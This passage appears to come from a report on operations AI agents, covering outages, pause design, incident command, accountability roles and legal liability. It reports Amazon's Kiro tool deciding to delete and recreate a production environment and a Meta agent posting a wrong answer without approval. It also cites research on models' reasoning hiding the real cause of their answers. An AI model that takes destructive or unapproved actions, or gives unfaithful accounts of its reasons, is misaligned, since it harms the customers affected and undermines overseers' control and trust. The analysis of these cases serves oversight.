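Microsoft's repair shows how much this can vary. According to the newspaper El Cronista, each gateway server needed five steps. Engineers directed this work, but suppose an agent had been doing it and somebody pressed a pause button:

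| Last step completed | What the pause leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Take the server out of service | A failed server that receives no traffic |
| Restart it | A running server that still has the defect |
| Install the patch | A patch that has no effect until the next restart |
| Restart it again | A repaired server that receives no traffic |
| Return it to service | Nothing unfinished |

In four of the five cases, the region is short one server until somebody finishes the job. If the agent were repairing half the region at once, the pause would keep half the region out of service.

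Pausing an agent also can't cancel a command that another system has already accepted. At PocketOS, the deletion took a single request, so pausing the agent afterwards would have changed nothing. Actus tracks long-running operations after it starts them, so it may be able to cancel some, but only if the underlying system allows it.

Some changes stalled during AWS's outage without anyone pausing them. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. Credentials expired during the outage and replacements began, but they could not finish because EC2 could not start new machines. The affected clusters stayed in a state AWS labels "modifying" and could not answer queries. At 6:45 a.m. engineers acted to stop more of these replacements from piling up. AWS finished restoring the clusters at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more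 than 25 hours after it restored DynamoDB's DNS entries.

Turning off automation can also fix the problem. On the same morning, AWS's health checks were testing new servers before their network settings had fully arrived. The results alternated between failure and success, so software kept removing working capacity from the load balancers, which distribute traffic. This automation also collided with work in progress, because it treated servers that were still being set up as broken. Engineers disabled the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and healthy capacity came back into service. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., shortly after EC2 had recovered.

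The load balancers recovered because disabling the automation also let the removed capacity return. A pause button for agents should likewise do more than halt them. It could show the engineer every unfinished action and offer a choice for each: stop now, finish the current server and then stop, or undo. An agent restarting twelve servers should usually finish the current one, but a deletion should stop at once. Companies need to make these choices in advance for common actions, since an engineer pressing an emergency button won't have time to think through each one.

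Resuming a paused agent is also risky, because the agent may lose its lock and an engineer may change the system during the pause. If the agent then continues from where it stopped, it applies an old plan after an old check, as AWS's delayed Enactor did. It is safer to cancel the remaining steps and have the agent diagnose the system again.

Pausing every agent also stops those doing useful work elsewhere. After the outage, AWS disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them. AWS describes such automation as crucial for adding capacity and handling hardware failures, so people or other software have to do that work while it is off. For most collisions, pausing only the agents that touch the affected service would be enough.

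### Who commands when agents join the response

Microsoft's engineers had difficulty coordinating during the November outage. *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, says that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to keep a coherent picture of their hypotheses and decisions. The messages averaged about one every eight seconds over the outage. According to El Cronista, the engineers did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, that the problem was missing servers and not a spike in traffic.

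Microsoft plans to have AI agents help engineers analyse diagnostic data, which could shorten those three hours. But if agents also make changes, the incident commander has to keep track of more work in progress, and that work moves faster.

Klein, Woods and colleagues argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) that people who work together rely on an agreement, usually unspoken, to keep coordinating. In their view, an agent that joins a team has to accept direction, be predictable enough for others to plan around, and help maintain common ground, the shared knowledge that lets people interpret each other's actions. They also warn that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. This applies to operations agents, whose main advantage over scripts is that they choose an action to suit the situation.

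At 10:04 the agent and the engineer lacked common ground. If the agent had announced that it would restart the orders database in sixty seconds because of a blocked connection, the engineer could have objected. Checkout would have stayed slow for one more minute. But an announcement works only if the right person sees it, and she might have missed it in an incident chat with a new message every eight seconds. Klein and colleagues say a team member should limit the effort that coordination takes. An agent could do this by sending its notice to whoever has declared work on the database instead of everyone in the chat.

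Google's AI Operator has some of these qualities. An engineer can comment on each step of its investigation or redirect it, and it hands over its notes when it gives up. Google is also adopting a common protocol for specialised agents to communicate. An agent that manages a rollout could use this to warn one that repairs servers, although the white paper doesn't report a case where this prevented a collision.

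NeuBird's December 2026 product goes further and makes the agent the incident commander. In the interview that Stevens reported, the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said that one customer had a 900-person chat channel just for sorting incidents. NeuBird's agent relies on what he calls a context engine, which maps in real time how the customer's services relate to each other. The idea is sensible, because software can read eleven chats at once and keep a list of who is changing what, which is a large part of an incident commander's job. But these are a vendor's claims, made in an interview at the conference where the product launched, and the article gives no results from incidents that the agent has commanded. A map of services also wouldn't show the purpose of the engineer's migration unless she had declared it.

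A commander also has to decide which service to sacrifice for another and tell colleagues to stop. If the agent in command also proposes repairs, it decides whether its own changes go ahead. The agent must also stay available during the outage. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that failed on 12 November, so an agent that ran on the same gateways might have been unreachable.

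A more cautious arrangement would have the agent keep the list while a person holds command. When the checkout fails at night and nobody answers, the agent may have to act alone within the limits the retailer has set. When the engineer joins, the agent would show her every change it had made and any that were unfinished. Once she accepted command, it could make no further changes until she gave it a task. The handover has to be explicit, because otherwise she may start her own repair assuming that the agent has stopped.

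An incident commander has no authority over another company's agents. On 20 October 2025, AWS limited requests for new virtual servers so that its systems could recover. A customer's agent that detected a shortage of servers and kept requesting more would have worked against that recovery. AWS could have refused the requests but could not have ordered the agent to stop making them.

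## Who answers for the disruption inside the organisation

During the retailer's January migration, the operations agent restarted the orders database while an engineer's script was moving orders, and the refunds desk could no longer find a fifth of them. The head of the refunds desk will want to know who is responsible. That question has several meanings, and the answer to each may be a different person.

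### Causing, explaining, deserving blame and repairing

Both the restart and the undeclared migration caused the disruption, since the refunds desk would have kept its orders if either had not happened. The manager who put the agent into service owes the desk an explanation, because the agent can generate one but cannot commit the company to doing things differently. Blame depends on what people knew and could reasonably have done, and perhaps nobody deserves it here. Somebody must still repair the damage, probably the engineer, because she knows the script.

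In *Responsibility and Fault* (1999), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended making people deal with damage that was not their fault, though this may seem unfair. He argued that because people take credit when their choices turn out well, they should also accept the consequences when their choices turn out badly. By that reasoning, a retailer that benefits from an agent's fast repairs should also answer for the agent's bad repairs.

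*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between which agent caused an outcome and who authorised its action. The cause may be unclear because the records are incomplete or because the decisive step is hard to identify from them. Better record-keeping helps with both. But sometimes no single step was decisive, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable. The migration is close to this case, so the company can attribute the cause only to everyone involved, though it can still name one person responsible for explaining what happened.

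### The Kiro outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, had an outage in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported on 19 February 2026 that Amazon's Kiro coding tool had caused it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The reports do not describe the original problem.

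The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the result "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the interruption brief and said no customers had enquired about it. It had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. It had earlier told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

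The two sides agree that the outage happened, that an AI tool was involved and that somebody's permissions were too broad, but they disagree about the cause. Amazon's statement does not give the length of the outage, and it "neither confirmed nor denied" that Kiro had deleted a production environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes. Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

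They also dispute whether there was a second event. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees said Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding assistant, had been involved in an earlier outage of a different system. According to Reuters, the newspaper placed both outages in December, so the date is also uncertain. Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", although its statement to The Decoder mentioned safeguards added after "these events". An internal failure that Amazon does not count as affecting AWS would fit all these statements, but no public source confirms that one occurred.

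### Whether any tool could have done the same

Amazon argued that AI was involved by "coincidence" and that any developer tool or manual action could cause the same problem. Amazon is right about the permissions. If Kiro's role (the named set of permissions it was using) allowed the deletion, a script or an engineer running the same command with that role would have had the same result, and a narrower role would have stopped all of them.

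But a permission causes a deletion only when it is used, and people and tools differ in how likely they are to use it that way. A script deletes an environment only if a programmer included that step, and an engineer fixing a fault would usually try something less drastic first. An agent may choose deletion without being told to, and AWS writes in its guidance on securing coding agents that they can modify "even entire environments". Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but the reports of its reply include no figures. If the newspaper's sources are right, each side is describing only part of the cause, because the outage required both the broad role and Kiro's choice to delete.

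Amazon's argument also leaves open who chose the permissions. The engineer using Kiro may not have configured the role, and if an administrator did, "user error" refers to the wrong person. If a central team designed the role for many engineers, the mistake was more organisational than individual. If AWS generally gave AI tools their operators' permissions, the permissions resulted from a policy rather than a mistake in one configuration.

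AWS added peer review only after the disruption, which shows that its management controlled a safeguard the engineer could not have imposed on everyone else. The Decoder writes that this timing "sits uneasily" with blaming the user. It is weaker evidence against user error than it seems, because a company can sensibly add a safeguard after a real user error.

Amazon's other defence is that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. The product's documentation describes a weaker default: the *Autopilot* page says that in the default mode the agent edits files without asking at each step. The *Privacy and security* page says that commands need approval unless they match the user's list of trusted commands. Kiro checks only how a command begins, so an engineer who trusted every command starting with "aws" would also have let the agent run deletion commands without approval.

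These pages date from May and August 2026 and may not describe Kiro as it was in December. If commands did need approval then, the engineer either approved the deletion, had already trusted that kind of command, or used Kiro in a set-up where the default did not apply. The engineer's share of the fault would differ in each case, and Amazon has not said which it was.

### Meta's March 2026 incident

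An employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information, which saw Meta's incident report, wrote that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong. The agent itself changed nothing in production, but an employee followed its answer, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. It said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

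The agent, which several headlines called "rogue", posted without approval, but the post did not open the data to anyone. Meta's spokesperson made this point, Futurism reported, and added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot because a footer on the post said so. In the spokesperson's view, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

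That is probably true, but other measures might also have prevented it. The forum could have held the agent's answer until the engineer approved it, or Meta could have required a second person to approve any change that widens access to user data. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned additional, unspecified issues. The footer showed readers who had written the answer, but not which part of it was wrong.

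Limiting the agent's credentials would not have helped. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* observes that the agent needed no privileged access, only someone who trusted its output. The same was true that month at Amazon's online shop, where an engineer followed an AI tool's outdated advice.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns does not simply follow rules its makers wrote, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict its behaviour. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible, and there is nobody else to hold responsible. Society must then give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

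*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes cases where it would be hardest to hold anyone accountable. An agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. An operations agent inside a company is an easier case, because somebody issued its credentials and somebody can revoke them.

The main objection is that people can foresee a kind of harm without predicting the particular act. Perhaps nobody at AWS expected Kiro to delete that environment that day. But Kiro's *Security considerations*, last updated in June 2026, warns that the agent might shut down running servers when asked to "optimize" a customer's servers. Someone who knows this can limit what the agent can delete, even without knowing what it will attempt.

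*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) goes further and argues that bureaucracies can and must attribute all responsibility for their results to people, including results that AI helped to produce. A defender of Matthias could answer that assigning someone a duty doesn't make them blameworthy. This is a fair reply, but it concerns only blame. If a well-designed agent with narrow permissions does something harmful that nobody could have anticipated, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The company can still decide in advance who will explain the harm and who will repair it.

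### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish compares the human operator, whose taking the blame protects the technology, to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her argument that no certification covered the interaction between crew and automation. Since the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification covered, "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot". Amazon reasons similarly that Kiro acted within its permissions, so the remaining error was the user's. Amazon also sells Kiro, which gives it a commercial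 reason to prefer this explanation.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) supports Elish for joint work. In its experiments, when a person and an AI shared responsibility for a task, participants shifted responsibility onto the person, although the scenarios gave them no reason to. The paper also cites earlier studies with the opposite result, in which people readily blamed algorithms for errors, or blamed AI more than a human for the same error. Participants in the team experiments were judging described scenarios, and managers reviewing a real outage have more information and more at stake.

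The operator may actually be at fault, and calling them a moral crumple zone can excuse carelessness. *A Moral Agency Framework* offers a useful test, which is whether a person with something to lose also had discretion. If they did, they are fairly accountable, and if not, they are in a moral crumple zone. Meta's employee could choose whether to follow the advice, so the label fits only partly. It would fit better if the employee had no practical way to check the advice. For the AWS engineer, the fit depends on whether Kiro prompted them before the deletion.

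### Five roles and three questions

A company can avoid both problems by asking the same questions about the same roles after every disruption. The operator sets the agent to work. The permission owner decides what its credentials allow, and the approver accepts or refuses its changes. The owner of the agent service is the manager who puts it into use and sets its rules, and the supplier makes it. The reviewers ask what each of them controlled, knew and could have prevented.

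The agent is not on this list, although its actions belong in the explanation of what caused the disruption. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that people reviewing AI failures are tempted to treat the model as if it were the organisational actor. The organisation decided how much authority to give the model.

For the Kiro outage, assuming the Financial Times's sources are right, the answers are as follows:

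| Role | Controlled | Knew | Could have prevented the outage by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: the engineer | The task, and probably Kiro's settings | That Kiro was changing production; perhaps not how broad the role was | Refusing the deletion, if Kiro asked |
| Permission owner: whoever configured the role | What the role could delete | Not public | Removing the right to delete the environment |
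| Approver: nobody | Nothing | Nothing | Refusing, if AWS had required a second person |
| Owner of the agent service: managers at AWS | Whether Kiro used operators' permissions and whether peer review applied | Not public, though an employee called the outages foreseeable | Giving Kiro a narrower role or requiring review |
| Supplier: the Kiro product team | Default settings and warnings | Not public for December 2025 | Making Kiro ask before any deletion, whatever the user's settings |

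Someone in a given role is at fault only if they had some control, knew of the risk or should have found out, and had a practical way to prevent the harm. On this evidence, the managers have the most to explain. They could have stopped the deletion in two ways and were also encouraging staff to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. It would be premature to blame the engineer without knowing whether Kiro asked for approval.

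Kiro's documentation tells users, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." This reasonably reminds a customer to choose the settings with care. But the sentence can't settle who is responsible inside Amazon, which is both the supplier and the user. (Whether such terms bind outside customers is a legal matter.)

At Meta, two people shared the operator's role. The engineer who ran the agent chose the question but apparently did not control whether the agent posted its answer. Another employee followed the advice and made the harmful change. That employee knew a bot had written the answer and could have checked it. The permission owner had allowed an employee's change to expose sensitive data, and perhaps could have prevented this by requiring a review. Nobody approved the agent's post, and the reports do not mention whether anyone reviewed the change. The owner of the agent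 service could have required approval before the agent posted. Meta also supplied the tool, although the reports do not name the underlying model or its maker. On the known facts, the employee who made the change bears more of the fault than the AWS engineer does in that incident, but not all of it.

An approver may have had no real chance to prevent the harm. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes organisations where agents produce changes so fast that reviewers still have the authority to approve them but can no longer verify them. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In that survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. People reviewing an incident therefore need to ask how many changes the approver had to judge that day and what information came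 with each.

A team that runs Kiro's own servers now uses an arrangement that makes the decision easier to trace. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent produced a diagnosis and a recommended action in 13 minutes and 35 seconds, and the on-call engineer read both and decided what to do. The engineer clearly controlled the decision, but most of what they knew came from the agent's report. If the diagnosis had omitted an important fact, the owner of the agent service would have had to answer for the omission.

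### Blameless review with a named owner

In a blameless post-incident review, reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They look for the conditions that made the mistake possible, without asking who should be punished. Google's 2016 book recommends this practice because engineers who expect punishment hide problems, and the company then can't fix them. Amazon has used its own review process, called Correction of Error, for more than two decades.

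By this standard, a review that stops at "user error" ends too early. Reviewers taking a blameless approach to the Kiro outage would ask why the role was too broad, why nobody noticed this earlier and why one person's mistake was enough to cause the outage.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) uses a protocol that helps with such questions. It reviews 22 failures of one AI agent system in which every automated indicator still looked healthy. For each failure, reviewers had to identify what triggered it, what amplified it and what concealed it. In the retailer's migration, the trigger was the restart. The amplifier was a design in which orders left the old table before the refunds desk could read the new one. The concealer was the checkout's recovery, which cleared the only alert. Each finding suggests a different repair, such as a monitor for the refunds desk. The protocol requires this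 analysis before any fix, which would be a bad rule when the checkout is down.

Naming an accountable owner is compatible with all this if the company appoints the owner before an incident and the owner's duty is to explain the disruption and get it repaired, with no presumption of fault. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes that people in named roles set an agent's limits, review exceptions and remain answerable for foreseeable effects. After an incident, the responsible team preserves the evidence, contacts those affected and approves the agent's return to service only after testing the correction.

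An owner whose promotion depends on the findings of the incident review has a reason to steer it towards blaming the operator, so somebody outside the owner's team should lead it. The company should deal with concealment or deliberate rule-breaking in a separate disciplinary process, because otherwise people will treat the review as a trial.

An agent's owner also needs the power to stop it or narrow its permissions. An owner without that power is another moral crumple zone, blamed for actions they couldn't control. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted every agent problem to have a clear owner, but said companies struggle to oversee every agent and its decisions. They also feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks with nobody to switch them off.

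### Records and the agent's own account

The three questions are only answerable from records that existed before the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent, with timestamps and identifiers for the session and the model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's connected systems and how much autonomy it had for each action. For an operations agent, the reviewers need at least the following:

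- the request that made the change, the credential it used, and the system's state before and after;
- the role's permissions at that moment, and who had last changed them;
- the agent's mode and list of trusted commands, and who set them;
- the instructions, alerts and tool results that the agent received;
- what the approver saw, when they decided, and which rules required their approval.

These records would settle most of the argument about Kiro. The request log would show whether Kiro deleted the environment, the role's history would show who had made the role too broad, and the session log would show whether the engineer had a chance to refuse.

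As in the PocketOS and Replit cases, the agent's own explanation can't replace records of the incident, because the model writes it afterwards and has no separate memory of its reasons. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls such self-explanation a "post-hoc mirage" and recommends that investigators rely only on records the infrastructure captured at the time.

Reasoning that the agent wrote before acting is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it was part of the input to the action, but it may leave out what mattered. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which models were given sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. If the phrase about deleting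 and recreating the environment came from Kiro's own output, it is good evidence of what Kiro proposed but weaker evidence of why.

Investigators can test a suspected cause by rerunning the agent in a test copy of the system. Suppose they think a misleading error message led to a deletion. They could replay the recorded inputs fifty times with the message and fifty times without it. If the agent attempts the deletion in twenty runs with the message and one without, the message probably contributed. The test requires a complete record of the inputs and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time the review begins.

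## Legal liability and regulatory duties

A company can decide who explains a disruption and who repairs it, but contracts and the law determine how much of the loss the company can pass to a supplier, what its customers can claim, and whether a regulator can penalise it. Nobody can sue or fine the agent, so any claim or penalty has to be against a company or a person.

Suppose the retailer rents its operations agent for $30,000 a year from the cloud provider that hosts its shop. One night a disk fills up, and the agent makes room by deleting files that it takes to be temporary. The checkout is down for six hours, which costs the retailer $3.6 million at $10,000 a minute. Specialists rebuild the deleted order records for $200,000, but nobody can recover the family photos that customers had uploaded for printed calendars.

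### What suppliers' contracts cover

The retailer would look first at its contract with the supplier. AWS's customer agreement of June 2026 makes a customer "responsible for all activities that occur under your account", whether or not the customer authorised them, unless they result from AWS's breach of the agreement. An agent that works with the customer's permissions normally acts under the customer's account. AWS's service terms also treat anything its DevOps Agent and Kiro generate as the customer's content.

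If the retailer's supplier used these terms, the retailer would recover very little even if it proved a breach. The agreement excludes lost revenue, lost profits, the value of the customer's content and the unavailability of the service (apart from credits against the bill), which rules out the $3.6 million. The retailer could argue that the $200,000 for specialists is a direct cost and so not excluded, but the agreement caps any remaining liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to it. If only the agent gave rise to the liability, the cap is $30,000, regardless of how much the retailer pays for hosting.

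The cap protects both sides but does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's costs when an outsider sues. An AWS customer must indemnify AWS against outsiders' claims about the customer's use of the services. If shoppers sued the cloud provider over their photos, the retailer might have to pay for the provider's defence and any damages, with no limit.

AWS gives its customers an indemnity too. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded in August that AWS had extended it to DevOps Agent. In the May version of the terms, the indemnity applied only to claims that the AI's output infringes somebody's intellectual property, though a customer could easily assume that it also covers the agent's mistakes.

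Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, addresses the risk of agents' actions more directly in its *Terms of Service*. Users who turn on a feature that runs generated code without anyone reviewing it accept "all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code". A fuller copy of the clause at ConductAtlas lists system outages and data loss among those risks and makes the user solely responsible for safeguards and monitoring. Cursor commits to labelling the feature clearly. The clause covers only users who have enabled the feature, so it would apply to PocketOS only if the company had done so.

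Vendors accept the least liability for beta and preview products. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* warn that beta services may be unsuitable for production use, and limit Anthropic's liability for them to $1,000 or the customer's fees over the past 12 months, whichever is lower. AWS limits its liability for a preview to what the customer paid for it, so the limit for a free preview is zero.

Microsoft's terms for online services make the customer responsible for "the design, development and use of any application or AI agent it creates". This wording fits an agent that a company builds with Microsoft's tools better than it fits Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft builds. A clause on high-risk use covers any use in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. This might include a hospital that lets an agent repair its patient records system. The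 customer must then indemnify Microsoft without a cap, even against claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

An agent from one supplier can also damage a service hosted by another, as happened at PocketOS. Hosting companies have begun to address this in their terms. According to a forum's copy of *Updates to legal terms* from the hosting company Vercel, its marketplace terms now count third-party tools as authorised users, whose actions bind the customer. A customer may therefore bear the loss under its contracts with both the agent's supplier and the host.

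Suppliers have a reasonable argument for such terms. The customer chooses the agent's permissions, keeps the backups and decides whether a person approves each change, and a supplier that charges $30,000 cannot insure every customer against losses of millions. But the customer cannot inspect the model or correct its errors of judgement, and may not notice a risky default setting. Even if the retailer had limited the agent's permissions and kept good backups, the same terms would leave it with nearly all of the loss from a bad choice by the agent. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms or buy insurance.

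### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

AWS's exclusions cover every legal basis for a claim, so the retailer could not avoid them simply by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract. However, the agreement exempts liability that the law does not allow a party to limit. Courts in many US states refuse to enforce limits on liability for gross negligence, which Georgia law defines as a failure to take even slight care. A pending Georgia case shows how much can depend on whether negligence counts as gross.

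On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its Falcon software. The update was an ordinary software release, not the act of an AI agent, and it reached customers' machines automatically. More than 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, and Delta Air Lines puts its loss at $500 million. ITPro reports 5,000 cancelled flights, while Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports 7,000.

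On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court allowed most of Delta's lawsuit to go ahead. Jones reported for The Register that she dismissed the claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission but kept those of negligence and computer trespass. She also kept the claim of gross negligence.

Delta alleges that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent because it barely tested the update and released it to everyone at once instead of in stages. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge's summary of Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. The judge also relied on a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". Because a judge has to read the allegations in Delta's favour at this stage, she decided only that they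 would amount to gross negligence if proved.

The amount Delta could recover depends heavily on this claim. CrowdStrike says that its contract with Delta and Georgia law cap the damages, and its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told The Register that he expected a cap in the single-digit millions of dollars if the claims had any merit. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also say that Delta turned down their offers of help, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. A court that accepted this could reduce the damages, since an injured party generally has to take reasonable steps to limit its loss.

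In its trespass claim, Delta says CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports, and through an unauthorised backdoor into Delta's systems. This part of the case is the closest to a dispute over an agent that changes a system during a freeze, because both concern permission.

The retailer would struggle to make a trespass claim if it had given the agent credentials that allowed the deletion. Its argument would be stronger if the supplier had altered the agent to bypass a restriction the retailer had set, and a written freeze would help show what the retailer had permitted. But Georgia's trespass law also requires the defendant to have known that it had no authority, and it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine when an agent chooses the action.

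Negligence would be the easier claim for the retailer because it concerns the supplier's conduct, not what happened inside the model. The retailer might allege that the supplier gave a new model to every customer's agent on the same day without testing whether the model deleted files it should have kept. The retailer would need the supplier's test records to prove this. Courts in some states would also bar the claim if the losses were purely financial, unless the supplier broke a duty that exists apart from its contract with the retailer.

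Delta's case was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly and ITPro, and no court had yet decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Texas, has dismissed two lawsuits by people who had no contract with CrowdStrike. He dismissed one by airline passengers in June 2025 because a US law that deregulated the airlines overrides such claims. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a judgment for CrowdStrike, apparently in the passengers' case. Pitman dismissed the other lawsuit, by CrowdStrike's shareholders, because they had failed to show that the company meant to mislead them.

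The passengers lost because of a rule specific to airlines, so the retailer's shoppers would not necessarily lose. The shareholders' case was about what CrowdStrike had told investors and has little bearing on who pays for a disruptive change.

### Product liability in the European Union

In the European Union, the shoppers with lost photos may have a claim that does not depend on negligence or a contract. Directive 2024/2853 requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The directive applies to products that suppliers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

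The directive protects only natural persons, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses the data privately.

The agent's deletion would therefore produce these results:

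| Loss | Can the person or company claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The retailer's $3.6 million from the outage | No, because the retailer is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| The retailer's order records | No, because they are a company's business data |
| A shopper's family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective and the deletion caused a loss |
| A wedding photographer's pictures for clients | No, because she used them in her work |
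| A shopper's wasted evening when the checkout was down | No, because an outage alone is not damage of a kind the directive covers |

The shopper would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would be difficult without the agent's records, so the directive allows courts to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

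The supplier could reply that the retailer gave the agent far too much access, which might help show that the agent was not defective. If the agent was defective, the retailer's mistake does not reduce what the supplier owes the shopper, and the supplier cannot exclude this liability by contract. The supplier could try to recover the money from the retailer under an indemnity like AWS's, but the outcome would depend on national law.

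The amounts may be small. If the shopper can get the photos back from a backup for free, she may have suffered no material loss. If the photos are gone, national law determines whether she can claim for their sentimental value.

A retailer that built its own agent could be the defendant, because the directive also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. For most companies that buy an agent, though, the directive does not cover the main cost of a failed repair, which is their own lost business.

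### Management's duties at EU financial firms

Banks and other financial firms in the European Union have to satisfy a supervisor even if nobody sues them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how they manage their computer systems, and the rules on emergency changes described earlier supplement it. The Act does not cover an ordinary retailer, so suppose instead that a bank runs the same agent and the agent deletes payment records.

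The Act gives the bank's management body, usually its board, ultimate responsibility for managing the risks from its computer systems. The board has to:

- define, approve and oversee the arrangements for managing these risks;
- approve the plans for keeping services running and recovering from failures, and review them periodically;
- approve the policy on using outside technology suppliers;
- set up channels through which it learns of major incidents and of important changes that suppliers plan;
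- keep its own knowledge up to date, including through regular training.

The Act requires the bank to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to its systems in a controlled way. It does not exempt changes made by software, though the board does not have to approve each repair. A supervisor could therefore ask which approved procedure allowed the agent to delete payment records, and whether the board understood, when it approved the bank's policies, that an agent had this power. The supplier's assurance that the agent was safe would be a weak answer, because a firm that uses an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for complying with the Act.

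Suppliers' terms commonly leave the customer with the loss. Even if a bank negotiated an unusually generous contract that made the supplier pay for everything, its board would still have to answer to the supervisor. The Act also requires member states to let their supervisors penalise individual board members and other people responsible for a breach, subject to conditions in national law.

### Knight Capital's failed rollback

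In October 2013, the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, penalised the trading firm Knight Capital after a faulty software change and an attempted repair that made the problem worse. People made both changes to conventional software, but the case is a good guide to what a regulator examines after an incident.

Knight Capital's router was a program that split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Before trading on 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers. According to Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work.

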